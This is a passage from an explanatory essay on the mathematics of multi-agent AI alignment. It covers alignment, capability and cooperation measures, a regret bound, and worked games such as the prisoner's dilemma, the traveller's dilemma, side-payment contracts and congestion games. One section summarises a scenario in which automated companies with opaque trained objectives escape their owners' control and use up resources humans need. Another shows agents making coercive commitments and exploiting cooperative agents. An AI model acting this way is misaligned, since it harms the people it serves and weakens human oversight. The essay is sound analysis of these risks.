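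At AA, any *q* from 1/3 to 1 gives the same total of 11/3, but the cooperation term is 1/3 at one end of that range and 1 at the other, and the remainder makes up the difference. The game gives no reason to prefer one split over another, so the terms should not be treated as shares of the blame.

### Loyal agents that cooperate and still choose wrongly

Sourbut and colleagues first expected perfect alignment and perfect cooperation to be enough to give the principals their maximal welfare. They found that calibration is needed too, as in the phone call where Bo's assistant had Bo's utilities multiplied by four. A second game shows how Theorem 1 accounts for the loss from miscalibration. Two agents each choose X or Y, and nobody gets anything unless the choices match. Agent 1 has exactly its principal's utilities, and agent 2 has its principal's utilities multiplied by six.

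| Outcome | Principal 1 | Principal 2 | Principals' average | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both X | 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both Y | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 12 | 6.5 |
| Mismatch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both agents have an IA of 1. If they also make no mistakes and cooperate fully, they choose Y, which maximizes their welfare at 6.5. The principals then average 1.5 instead of 3.5, a loss of 2. Y is still Pareto-optimal, because principal 2 would be worse off under X.

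A moderate imbalance would have done no harm here. With a factor of *k*, the agents' totals are 6 + *k* for X and 1 + 2*k* for Y, so they pick Y only if *k* is above 5.

In Theorem 1, the remainder accounts for the whole loss because the misalignment and cooperation terms are both zero. The exchange rates are 1 and 1/6, and with *q* = 4/9 (again the ratio of total sizes) the remainder is 20/9, or about 2.22, which is close to the true loss of 2. Proposition 6 gives exactly 2. The extra 0.22 comes from replacing the agents' welfare at X, which is 6, with their maximum of 6.5.

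Perfect control and cooperation do guarantee an outcome that is Pareto-optimal for the principals (Proposition 3). A loyal agent's utility is a positive multiple of its principal's, plus a constant, so an outcome that was better for one principal and no worse for the rest would also be better for one agent and no worse for the other agents. It would therefore raise the agents' total welfare, which is impossible because that total is already at its maximum. If all the exchange rates also equal the same number *r*, a condition called perfect calibration, the principals' welfare is *r* times the agents' welfare plus a constant, and both are highest at the same outcome.

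Pareto-optimality is a weak guarantee because it doesn't specify how much weight each principal's utility gets. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proves that, when the set of attainable combinations of utilities is convex, a combination is Pareto-optimal exactly when one can find it by maximising weighted sums in sequence. One chooses weights, keeps the combinations with the highest weighted sum and, if several tie, chooses new weights to select among them. The set is convex when players can jointly randomise. In the game above, X is best whenever principal 2's weight is less than five times principal 1's, and Y is best whenever it is more. So if loyal agents cooperate perfectly, the principals know that the agents are maximising some weighted sum, but not whether it is the principals' own.

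Sourbut and colleagues claim in their introduction that solving all four problems is in general both necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. The sufficiency claim is strictly correct, because when CA is also 1, everyone has the same preferences and the weights cannot matter. But loyal agents can share one set of preferences only if their principals do, so calibration is also required when principals disagree. The measures have to be perfect only to guarantee a good outcome. In the corrected car game, car 2 has an IA of 5/6 and its passenger loses nothing.

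### When the remainder vanishes

*R* is zero at every outcome if all the exchange rates are equal or if the agents have a CA of 1. In the first case, setting *q* to the common exchange rate makes each factor *m̂*ᵢ − *q* *m*ᵢ zero. In the second, all the agents gain or lose the same normalised amount between any two outcomes, and setting *q* to the ratio of total sizes makes the factors sum to zero.

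With two agents, neither of which is indifferent between all outcomes, there is no other way to make the remainder *R* zero at every outcome with a single *q*. With three or more, other cancellations are possible. For example, two agents with identical preferences may have exchange rates, one too high and one too low, that average to the rate of a third agent with different preferences. *R* can also happen to be zero at a particular outcome, and it is always zero at *b*, as the cars' result at BA illustrates.

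Outside these cases, computing *R* requires the agents' payoffs at the outcome they reach, which is more than the measures supply. Proposition 9 gives a limit that does not depend on the outcome. With *q* equal to the ratio of total sizes, and *d*ᵢ for the distance between agent *i*'s normalised utilities and the group function μ from the definition of CA,

*R*(*s*) ≤ (2*K*/*n*) Σ |*m̂*ᵢ − *q* *m*ᵢ| *d*ᵢ

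The proof replaces each agent's utilities with μ. This can introduce one error at *b* and another at *s*, which is why the formula has a coefficient of 2. The remaining term is the change in μ times the sum of the factors, and that sum is zero. For each agent, the formula multiplies how far its weight is off by how far its preferences are from the group's. If either quantity is zero for every agent, the bound is zero.

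For the cars, each *d*ᵢ is 2/3 and each factor is 1 in absolute value, so *R* is at most 4/3. The actual remainder is half that at AA and exactly 4/3 at AB. Using 4/3 in Theorem 1 raises the bound at AA to 13/3, about 4.33. In the game with X and Y, Proposition 9 gives a bound of 25/9, about 2.78. The largest possible loss there is 3.5, so the bound still rules out the worst outcome.

### Small mistakes by individual agents

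With a single principal and a single agent, the theorem reduces to misalignment and the agent's mistakes, because there is nobody to cooperate with and no weighting to get wrong. An agent with an IC of 0.9 falls short of its best result by at most a tenth of its payoff range.

Research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to maximise a numerical reward, has gone further for this single-agent case. Developers often have to learn the reward function from data, and need to know how much harm an error in it could do. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) standardise two reward functions, measure the distance between them, and prove that this distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. Without standardisation, two functions that rank every course of action in opposite orders could be arbitrarily close together if both were small. The upper bound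 holds for any pair of policies (rules for choosing actions), whereas an earlier bound by Gleave and colleagues held only for optimal ones. The lower bound means that serious harm is always possible when the distance is large. Skalse and colleagues conclude that any other distance that gives both bounds must match theirs up to constant factors.

Proposition 6 corresponds to the upper bound in this result. Sourbut and colleagues do not prove a corresponding lower bound, and none is possible for the regret at the outcome actually reached, because failures can cancel. In the example of Ada and Bo, the misconfiguration of Ada's assistant and its poor cooperation with Bo's loyal one cancelled, and the two assistants settled on the morning slot.

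Several agents together can also lose far more from small mistakes than one agent can. In the following game, two agents each choose A, B or C. The table shows an agent's payoff for each combination of its own choice and the other's.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plays A** | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| **Plays B** | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| **Plays C** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A is the best choice whatever the other agent does, so the only Nash equilibrium gives both agents 1,000, their ideal result. Now suppose both play B. Each gets 9 and could get at most 10 by switching, so each has an IC of 0.9, yet each gets 991 less than if both had played A. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such games exist even when the ICs fall short of 1 by an arbitrarily small amount. The term *w*(0) − *w*(ε) in Theorem 1 can therefore be nearly as large as the whole range of the agents' welfare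 even when every IC is close to 1.

In many games, small mistakes do less damage. If every ε-Nash equilibrium lies within a distance Δ of an exact equilibrium, the term is at most 2Δ times the average range of the agents' payoffs. With a Δ of 0.01, the agents lose at most 2 per cent of that range to individual mistakes. For the two cars, the term is zero if at least one makes few enough mistakes.

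### The gap between ideal and maximal welfare

Theorem 1 measures regret from the principals' maximal welfare, so it leaves out whatever they lose because their wishes conflict. Proposition 7 limits that loss through collective alignment. For the players of any one table,

ideal welfare − maximal welfare ≤ (*K*/*n*) × (*m*₁ + … + *m*ₙ) × (1 − CA)

The argument replaces each player's normalised utility at their favourite outcome with μ. The error is at most *K* times the player's distance from μ, and the weighted average of those distances is 1 − CA by definition. The value of μ at a player's favourite outcome is at most its value at the outcome that is best for the group. Summing over the players gives the inequality.

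For the cars, ideal welfare is 6 and maximal welfare is 4, so the gap is 2. The formula also gives (6/2) × 2/3 = 2, so it is exact here. Each car differs most from μ at its own favourite outcome, and both favourites are best for the cars as a group, so both steps of the argument hold with equality. For the passengers, the formula gives (4/2) × 3/8 = 0.75, but the true gap is 0 because they disagree only about outcomes that are nobody's favourite. Like IA, the measure counts a disagreement in full even when it doesn't reduce welfare.

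Adding the bounds from Theorem 1 and Proposition 7 gives an upper bound on how far the principals fall short of their ideal welfare. For the passengers at AA, this bound is 3.67 + 0.75 = 4.42, and the actual shortfall is 2.5. The calculation must use the principals' own collective alignment. Sourbut and colleagues note that one could approximate it from the agents' collective alignment and the individual alignments, but the resulting bound would be looser.

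### How good the measures must be

In most cases, the misalignment term determines whether the bound is useful. When a principal's payoffs are centered on their midpoint and measured by the maximum norm, their span is twice their size, so each principal contributes 2(1 − IA) times the span of their payoffs, before averaging. If every IA is 0.9, the term is a fifth of the average span. If every IA is 0.5, the term equals the average span, which regret can never exceed anyway, so the bound gives no information.

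One poorly aligned agent can be enough to make the bound uninformative. Ada's assistant with the old settings has an IA of 1/3, while Bo's has an IA of 1. When the two assistants book the afternoon, they have no regret of their own and perfect calibration, so the bound equals the misalignment term, which is 16. Ada and Bo lose 5, and they could lose at most 15.

If Ada's assistant is loyal instead, the bound is exact. The agents' table then equals the principals' table, and settling on the afternoon gives a CC of 0.5. The theorem's bound is (1 − 0.5) × (15 − 5) = 5, which is what Ada and Bo lose. When agents are fully loyal and calibrated, the principals' regret is always a fixed multiple of the agents' regret, so an accurate estimate of how well the agents cooperate gives a tight bound on the principals' loss. The theorem is therefore most informative for agents that are already well controlled.

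The misalignment term also depends on the number of outcomes, at least with Euclidean length. If the payoffs stay equally spread out, the size of a utility function grows with the square root of the number of outcomes. Going from 10 outcomes to 1,000 makes the sizes ten times larger, so 1 − IA must be ten times smaller to keep the misalignment term the same. As with car 2, this is because a total disagreement that looks slight when spread over a thousand outcomes could be concentrated in the one outcome that matters. In simulations by Sourbut and colleagues, the bound became looser in larger games.

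The worst equilibrium, on which *w*(0) depends, is also hard to find in large games. For some classes of games, such as traffic on congested roads, known bounds on the price of anarchy can be used instead.

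## Two social dilemmas in which loyal agents lose almost everything

The cooperation term in Theorem 1 remains even when every agent is loyal and makes no mistakes. Sourbut and colleagues use two well-known *social dilemmas* to show how large the resulting loss can be. In a social dilemma, players who each look after their own payoff all end up worse off than they could have been.

### The prisoner's dilemma

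The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects, each of whom gets a lighter sentence by testifying against the other. Here two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 0.95, 0.95 | 0, 1 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 1, 0 | 0.05, 0.05 |

Defecting raises the payoff of an agent's own principal by 0.05 and lowers the other principal's by 0.95, whatever the other agent does. If both agents have exactly their principals' utilities and always play a best response, every IA and IC is 1. Both agents then defect, which is the only Nash equilibrium, and each principal gets 0.05 instead of the 0.95 they would get if both agents cooperated.

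The principals' ideal welfare is 1, and their average would be 0 if both could get their worst result at once. The loss of 0.9 is so 90 per cent of the whole range. Lemma 2 generalises this by setting the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 − *x*/2 and for mutual defection at *x*/2, which makes the share lost 1 − *x*. With an *x* of 0.01, loyal and rational agents lose 99 per cent. The share can get arbitrarily close to 100 per cent, but *x* can't be exactly 0, because defecting would then gain nothing.

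Theorem 1 gives the exact loss in this game. The agents are loyal and calibrated and make no mistakes, so only the cooperation term remains. With a CC of 0, it equals 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A CC of 0.5 would guarantee an average of 0.5, but the average is also 0.5 when one agent cooperates and the other exploits it, so a CC of 0.5 may still leave one principal with nothing.

The conflict between the principals, rather than the agents' failure to overcome it, could explain the loss in the first game, because the players' CA is low. It is 0 with the midpoint and the maximum norm, although both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and about 0.26 with the mean and Euclidean length. The second game rules out this explanation.

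### The traveller's dilemma

An airline loses two travellers' identical suitcases and asks each of them, separately, what the suitcase was worth. It pays both travellers the lower of the two claims. If the claims differ, the lower claimant also gets a bonus for honesty and the higher claimant pays a penalty. Suppose that claims are whole dollars from 1 to *k*, that the bonus is $2 and the penalty $1, and that each traveller sends an agent to make the claim. (These amounts reproduce the quantities in the proof by Sourbut and colleagues.) With five possible claims, an agent's payoffs are:

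| | Other claims 1 | Other claims 2 | Other claims 3 | Other claims 4 | Other claims 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claims 1** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Claims 2** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Claims 3** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| **Claims 4** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Claims 5** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The pair does best if both claim 5. But an agent that expects the other to claim 5 would rather claim 4, since it gives up $1 and collects the $2 bonus. If the other agent expects a claim of 4, it would rather claim 3, and so on down. The undercutting stops only when both claim 1, because neither can go lower and going higher incurs the penalty. Randomizing doesn't create another equilibrium, because an agent that might make the highest claim always gains by lowering it. So in the only equilibrium each agent gets $1, however many claims are available.

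Adding more claims brings the agents' preferences closer together, because their payoffs differ by at most $3 at any outcome while the range of possible payoffs, from 0 to *k* + 1, grows. With the midpoint and the maximum norm, CA is 1 − 3/(*k* + 1). The equilibrium costs each principal *k* − 1 dollars, or 1 − 2/(*k* + 1) of the range.

| Number of claims | CA | Share of the range lost |
|---|---|---|
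| 2 | 0 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.73 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.97 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 99.8% |

Both columns approach 1, which is Lemma 4. (The last line of the published proof has 1/(*k* + 1) where the calculation above it implies 2/(*k* + 1), but the limit is the same.) The first row is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The choice of norm makes little difference in large games. With the mean and Euclidean length, CA is about 0.94 for 100 claims.

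By Proposition 7, a high CA does guarantee that the best available outcome is close to ideal. With 100 claims, maximal welfare is 100 and ideal welfare is 101. But the agents may not reach the best available outcome. Undercutting by one dollar gains an agent only one dollar, but that is enough reason to do it at every step, and 99 such steps eliminate nearly all of the welfare.

When CA is exactly 1, all players have the same preferences, so nobody can gain by moving away from the best outcome, and it is always an equilibrium. The agents can still get stuck in a worse equilibrium, but if the game has only one equilibrium, it must be the best outcome. The traveller's dilemma shows that this guarantee no longer holds if preferences differ even slightly.

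### Mistakes that do harm and mistakes that help

Lemma 5 concerns the opposite situation, in which the only equilibrium is ideal and the danger comes from small individual errors. One example is the game with options A, B and C, in which two slightly mistaken agents got 9 each instead of 1,000. In the general version, each agent gets 1 if both play A. An agent that plays A when the other plays B gets *x*, and if both play B, each gets (1 − ε)*x*. An agent that plays B or C gets 0 in every other case.

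When both play B, each agent is only a fraction ε short of its best response, yet each gets less than *x* instead of 1. Because ε and *x* are independent, both can be made small, so that agents who look almost perfectly competent end up with almost nothing. IC does not reflect this loss because, once the other agent plays B, an agent can get at most *x*.

The lemma describes a worst case, and agents with the same ICs may do very well. Let ε and *x* both be 0.01. If both agents always play B, each has an IC of 0.99 and gets about 0.01. If each plays A but randomly plays B 1% of the time, each still has an IC of about 0.99 but gets about 0.98. The bad outcome requires each agent to make its mistake in response to the other's. If either switched to A, the other could gain far more by switching too.

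In the prisoner's dilemma, mistakes help the group. An agent that cooperates by accident lowers its own principal's payoff by 0.05 and raises the other's by 0.95. If each agent does this one time in ten, both have an IC of 0.9, and the principals' average payoff rises from 0.05 to 0.14. In the traveller's dilemma with 100 claims, an even smaller error could recover all the lost welfare. Against a claim of 100, the best reply earns 101, the worst earns 3, and a matching claim of 100 earns 100, so two agents that both claim 100 each have an IC of about 0.99.

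Theorem 1 does not account for such luck, because it uses the worst outcome that the agents' mistakes allow, which in the prisoner's dilemma is still mutual defection. Making loyal agents more rational can therefore leave their principals worse off, unless the agents also become better at cooperating.

### Are all four measures necessary?

Sourbut and colleagues call success on all four measures both necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. To support the claim of necessity, each lemma gives an example of a game in which something goes wrong. These examples prove that a good outcome isn't *guaranteed* without success on all four measures, but they don't prove that most games will go badly without it.

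Collective capability is the clearest example of a property whose importance depends on the game. Loyal agents in the prisoner's dilemma lose nearly everything without it, but the two cars don't need it once car 1 has the same payoffs as its passenger. The effect of individual capability also varies. Lemma 5 shows that small failures of it can cause severe welfare losses, while in the prisoner's dilemma such failures improve welfare.

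Individual alignment is not always necessary either. Ada and Bo lost 5 to misalignment, but misalignment can also help. Suppose each loyal agent in the prisoner's dilemma is replaced with one that cares only about the two principals' average payoff. Each agent's IA, computed with the midpoint and the maximum norm, falls from 1 to 0.5. But cooperating is now the best response to anything the other agent does, so the principals get 0.95 each instead of 0.05, and the loss disappears.

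Whether collective alignment (CA) is necessary depends on what counts as a good outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, the loyal agents would reach the maximal welfare of 0.95 if they cooperated fully, even though CA under the maximum norm is 0. High CA among the principals matters only if outcomes are judged against ideal welfare, and even then it isn't always needed, as the case of the two passengers shows.

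So the claim holds if it means that in some games a failure on any one measure can reduce welfare, with ideal welfare as the standard for CA. This doesn't mean that a group with one low score must be doing badly. Scores just below 1 don't make a good outcome likely either, since in both the traveller's dilemma and the game of Lemma 5 a group can have nearly perfect scores and still lose almost everything.

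### Whether cooperation follows from control

One objection to Lemma 2 is that capable agents would foresee the loss of 0.9 and avoid it, for example by signing a contract or designing whatever institution they needed. If so, solving the control problem would be enough, because loyal and capable agents would solve the cooperation problem for their principals.

This disagreement surfaced around *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post by Andrew Critch, who had earlier co-written ARCHES. In its main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and eventually they use up resources that humans need to survive. In other versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate themselves instead of being replaced,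 but the ending is the same. Critch concludes that the cause is competitive pressure, which persists whichever companies or systems carry out each step, and that fixing individual AI systems would not be enough. He calls work on agents' preferences and work on competitive pressure complementary and "arguably necessary".

Critics of the story objected that its companies are not loyal to their owners. A loyal company would warn its board about what was coming and spend its profits as the shareholders wished. The text partly supports this objection, since it describes the companies' real objectives as opaque products of training that do not match human interests. The story therefore combines low individual alignment with poor cooperation, which makes it weaker evidence than the prisoner's dilemma that control alone is insufficient. It can still be defended, because the loss of control may itself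 result from a failure to cooperate. Each board might supervise its software less because its rivals do, while wishing that everybody would stop.

The formal results show that IC and CC can vary independently, but they don't rule out that competent agents tend to be cooperative in practice. IC is also a narrow kind of competence, since a very simple program can have an IC of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. The objection depends on agents being able to change the game.

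Sourbut and colleagues touch on this in a footnote. If the agents' ability to cooperate counts as part of the game, then defecting is the only thing to do in a *true* prisoner's dilemma. Agents with better ways to cooperate would be playing a different game. On this reading, the table with 0.95 and 0.05 describes agents that cannot make a deal. The practical question is then how often agents will be able to make one.

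### What contracts can and can't do

A very small contract is enough to escape the prisoner's dilemma. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies players who, before choosing their actions, can make binding promises to pay each other depending on the outcome. In the table above, suppose each agent promises to pay the other 0.1 if the other cooperates. If both cooperate, each still gets 0.95 because the two payments cancel. Defecting against a cooperator now yields only 0.9, and cooperating against a defector yields 0.1 instead of 0, so cooperating is the best choice whatever the other agent does.

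Promises can also make things worse. Geffner and colleagues illustrate an earlier result by Jackson and Wilkie with a version of chicken. The best outcome for the pair is that driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight, which gives them payoffs of 1 and 2. With the roles reversed, they get 2 and 0. Each gets −10 in a crash and 0 if both swerve. Driver 1 now promises to pay driver 2 an extra 20 if driver 1 alone swerves. Swerving alone would then leave driver 1 with −19, which is worse than a crash, so driver 1 will certainly go straight and driver 2 has to swerve. Driver 1 ends up with 2 instead of 1, the pair's total falls from 3 to 2, and driver 1 never has to pay the 20. A perfectly loyal and capable agent would make this promise because it benefits the agent's own principal.

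As a remedy, Geffner and colleagues propose letting players make promises only in small steps and continue only while everyone agrees. In one of their games, two players each get 0 at the only equilibrium, while another outcome would give them 10 and −3. Player 1 promises player 2 one more unit in each of six rounds, until the better outcome gives them 4 and 3. If either player breaks off early or tries something else, both return to the old equilibrium and get 0. The steps are too small for a single promise to upset that threat. The researchers prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, such a procedure can support any division of the maximal total that leaves every player better off than at the original equilibrium.

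This result supports the objection, but it shows only that cooperation *can* be an equilibrium. The agents still have to settle on it, and on one of the many ways to divide the gains. Geffner and colleagues think that a default rule, such as an equal split, would usually solve this. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* gives a less optimistic example of a related problem, in which two countries leave a dispute to brilliant strategists, who may still fail to settle on the same equilibrium and so end up at war.

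Contracts also depend on what someone can check. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two firms whose AI agents develop software together. A contract can forbid an agent to contribute nothing, but it can't require high effort if nobody can observe how much effort an agent makes, so both agents may settle for low effort. The promise to pay 0.1 for cooperation would fail for the same reason if neither side could tell whether the other had cooperated.

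In their general argument, Huang and colleagues group together circumstances that a contract can't distinguish between. The contract has to apply one rule to a whole group, even if the best action differs within it. They prove that if every available contract leaves some circumstances in which the best outcome is not an equilibrium, then self-interested agents lose some welfare on average whatever the contract. This follows almost directly from the assumption, so the theorem is only as persuasive as the claim that real contracts are incomplete in this way. That claim is plausible for complex projects, and Huang and colleagues accept that it fails when contracts can cover everything. The theorem shows only that the loss is above zero, so the loss could be small. They also found that language models did better when they could write contracts, but still did far worse than the best possible contract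 would allow.

Huang and colleagues conclude that agents should care about others' welfare as well as their own. In their model, an agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times the sum of everyone's payoffs. A small λ is enough in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting gains an agent 0.05 and lowers the sum by 0.9, so any λ above 1/18 makes cooperating the better choice. An agent that starts from its principal's utilities and has a λ of 0.06 still has an individual alignment (IA) of 0.95, calculated with the midpoint and the maximum norm. This drop of 0.05 from perfect alignment recovers the entire loss of 0.9.

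But both principals have to accept it. If only one sends such an agent, a selfish agent on the other side will exploit it, so Huang and colleagues want ways to certify to others that an agent is cooperative. Without certification, a principal gains 0.05 by sending a selfish agent, whichever kind the other principal sends, so the principals face the same prisoner's dilemma when they choose their agents.

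## Congested roads: what the price of anarchy measures and what it leaves out

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with a little concern for everyone's welfare recover the whole loss. Game theorists have studied such concern in a much larger family of games, in which drivers choose routes and slow each other down. They measure the loss by the price of anarchy (PoA) and have found that concern for others can raise the PoA as well as lower it.

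### From the ratio to the regret bound

Suppose that all payoffs are positive and the agents make no individual mistakes. Then *w*(ε) equals *w*(0), and the price of anarchy is *w*max/*w*(0), so the gap *w*max − *w*(0) equals (1 − 1/PoA) × *w*max. The cooperation term in Theorem 1, the bound on the principals' regret, becomes

*q* × (1 − CC) × (1 − 1/PoA) × *w*max

In the prisoner's dilemma, the price of anarchy is 0.95/0.05 = 19. With loyal agents, *q* = 1 and CC = 0, the formula gives 18/19 × 0.95 = 0.9, as before. Adding a constant to every payoff changes the ratio, as it did for Ada and Bo, but leaves the 0.9 loss unchanged, so the price of anarchy can be close to 1 even when the welfare loss is large.

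Travel times are costs, so for them the ratio is the highest total delay at any equilibrium divided by the lowest total delay possible. The cooperation term is then

*q* × (1 − CC) × (PoA − 1) × lowest average delay

The game with the two self-driving cars fits this form if we subtract each car's payoff from 9 and call the result its delay. With *x* cars on it, the autobahn takes 3*x* minutes and the beachfront road takes 2*x* + 5. The cars' total delay is 12 at equilibrium and 10 at best, so the price of anarchy is 1.2, compared with 4/3 when we calculated it from payoffs. The loss is 1 per car either way.

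The price of anarchy is a property of the game and, unlike CC, doesn't depend on how the agents play it. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 19 whether the agents end up with 0.05 each or with 0.95. Its value does depend on which equilibria are counted. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, gives the example of four drivers who each pick one of six roads, where the delay on a road in minutes is the number of cars on it. In every pure equilibrium, each driver has a road to themselves and takes 1 minute. In another equilibrium, every driver picks a road at random and the average is 1.5 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 if only pure equilibria are counted and at least 1.5 if mixed ones are included. Sourbut and colleagues define *w*(0) over mixed equilibria too, so only a bound that covers those can be used in Theorem 1.

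### Why selfish drivers lose at most a factor of 2.5

In a *congestion game*, each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and the delay on each resource depends only on how many players use it. Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973 and proved that they always have a pure equilibrium. Suppose delays are linear, so that a road with *x* cars takes *ax* + *t* minutes, where *a* and *t* are nonnegative and may differ between roads. Then the total delay at any equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the lowest possible total. Two groups of researchers proved this independently, and Roughgarden showed that their proofs follow the same pattern as many other proofs, which he called a *smoothness argument*.

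Let *s* be any outcome, let *o* be the outcome with the lowest total delay, and write *C* for total delay. Imagine that each driver in turn switches from their route in *s* to their route in *o*, while all the others stay where they are in *s*. Add up the delays that the switching drivers would face. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if this sum is never more than

λ*C*(*o*) + μ*C*(*s*)

for two constants λ and μ (which have nothing to do with the weights and the group function in the definition of CA). If *s* is an equilibrium, no driver gains by switching, so the drivers' actual total *C*(*s*) is no higher than the sum. Hence *C*(*s*) ≤ λ*C*(*o*) + μ*C*(*s*), and if μ is below 1, the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

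It remains to find the constants for linear delays. Take a road with *y* cars in *o* and *z* cars in *s*. A driver who switches onto it finds at most *z* + 1 cars there, including their own, and *y* drivers have this road on their route in *o*. The road therefore contributes at most *y*[*a*(*z* + 1) + *t*] to the sum. For whole numbers,

*y*(*z* + 1) ≤ (5/3)*y*² + (1/3)*z*²

To check this, multiplying by 3 and moving everything to one side gives 5*y*² + *z*² − 3*yz* − 3*y* ≥ 0. For *y* = 0, the left side is *z*², which is never negative. For *y* = 1, it is (*z* − 1)(*z* − 2), which is negative only between 1 and 2, where there are no whole numbers. For larger *y*, it is smallest at *z* = 1.5*y*, where it equals (11/4)*y*² − 3*y* and is positive. Summing the inequality over all the roads gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so λ/(1 − μ) = (5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2.

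*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) describes a small game that reaches this limit. The game has three drivers, three main roads (M1 to M3) and three side roads (S1 to S3), and every road takes one minute per car on it.

| Driver | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M1, S1 | M2, M3, S2 |
| 2 | M2, S2 | M3, M1, S3 |
| 3 | M3, S3 | M1, M2, S1 |

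If everyone takes the short route, no two cars share a road and each trip takes 2 minutes. If everyone takes the long route, there are two cars on each main road and one on each side road, so each trip takes 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 minutes. Yet no driver can save time by switching alone. If driver 1 switched to the short route, they would be the third car on M1 and the second on S1, and the trip would still take 5 minutes. The three drivers' total travel time is 15 minutes on the long routes and 6 on the short ones, a ratio of 2.5. Each main road has *y* = 1 and *z* = 2, and each side road has *y* = 1 and *z* = 1, which are the cases where the inequality above becomes an equality.

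The routes in this example do not look like a real map, but the limit doesn't depend on that. Kleer and Schäfer (2017), in *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games*, build on earlier work by Correa and colleagues to construct proper road networks where all drivers share one start and one destination, and the ratio comes arbitrarily close to 2.5.

The short routes are also an equilibrium, so loyal agents in this game may lose 3 minutes per passenger or nothing. The price of anarchy reflects only the 3-minute loss.

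### Drivers who are only roughly rational

The proof uses the equilibrium assumption only to compare each driver's actual route with one fixed alternative, the route in *o*, so it also works under much weaker assumptions. Roughgarden proves that any smoothness bound extends to mixed equilibria, to *correlated* equilibria (in which drivers may follow a mediator's recommendations) and to repeated play that never settles down. In the last case, the bound requires only that each driver's average delay over many days be about as low as the best single route would have given them. Simple learning algorithms achieve this even when an equilibrium is too hard to compute.

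The bound also weakens only gradually when drivers make mistakes. Suppose that each driver's delay is at most 1 + ε times what their best reply would give. Multiplying the right-hand side of the smoothness inequality by 1 + ε and solving again gives a ratio of at most

5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε)

for any ε below 2. (Roughgarden's worked example prints the numerator as 5 − 5ε, but his theorem gives 5 + 5ε.) The limit rises from 2.5 to about 2.9 when ε is 0.1, and to 5 when ε is 0.5.

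This ε differs from the shortfall 1 − IC defined earlier. If a driver's best route takes 10 minutes and the worst takes 110, a driver who takes 20 has an IC of 0.9 but an ε of 1. A driver on the slower of two routes that take 10 and 11 minutes has an IC of 0 but an ε of 0.1. Converting between them requires knowing how bad the worst route is. If it takes at most *r* times as long as the best, ε is at most (1 − IC)(*r* − 1). With an IC of 0.9 and an *r* of 3, ε is at most 0.2 and the total delay is at most 3.33 times the minimum.

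The game with options A, B and C lacks this protection. Its price of anarchy is 1, yet small mistakes can make the agents lose nearly everything. A good ratio at exact equilibria is therefore weak evidence about agents that make mistakes, unless the proof uses a smoothness argument or something similar.

### Agents that care about everyone's delay

Now suppose that each car's software puts some weight on the delay of all drivers. Chen and colleagues give each agent the cost

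(1 − α) × own delay + α × total delay

An α of 0 makes the agent selfish, and an α of 1 makes it care only about the total. Up to scale, this is the kind of agent Huang and colleagues recommend. The passengers still want short trips for themselves, and the price of anarchy still compares actual delays. As α rises, each agent's preferences move away from its passenger's and closer to the other agents'. When α is 1, all the agents want the same thing, so their CA is 1.

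The ordinary smoothness argument must change here because the agents' costs no longer add up to the total delay. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) proves that the ordinary argument does not give the best possible bound when individual costs always add up to more than the social cost. Chen and colleagues instead add the switching drivers' real delays to α times the effect of each switch on everyone else. They obtain the following bounds on the price of anarchy, some of which Caragiannis and colleagues had proved earlier for pure equilibria.

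| Kind of game | Selfish agents | Weight α | Full altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear delays | 2.5 | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 3 |
| Cost sharing among *n* players | *n* | *n*/(1 − α) | no limit |
| Utility games | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Identical drivers, one link each (pure equilibria) | 4/3 | 4/(3 + α) | 1 |

In a *cost-sharing game*, everyone who uses a facility pays an equal share of its fixed cost. Suppose ten players choose between a facility that costs 1 and one that costs 100, and each agent has an α of 0.9. If all ten use the expensive one, each pays 10. An agent that switched alone would save its principal 9, but the other nine would still have to cover the 100, so the group's total would rise by 1. The agent gives the saving a weight of 0.1 and the group's extra cost a weight of 0.9. Both come to 0.9, so it has no reason to switch. Selfish agents would switch, but these agents can stay where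 they are, and the group then pays 100 instead of 1.

*Utility games* cover problems such as placing facilities, in which each new site adds less to welfare the more sites there already are. In the example Chen and colleagues use, player 1 takes item 1 or item 2, player 2 takes item 1 or nothing, and welfare is the number of different items taken. If player 1 has item 1 and player 2 has nothing, welfare is 1. It would be 2 if player 1 moved to item 2 and player 2 took item 1, but neither move raises welfare by itself, so altruism can't help.

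### Why shared goals can preserve a traffic jam

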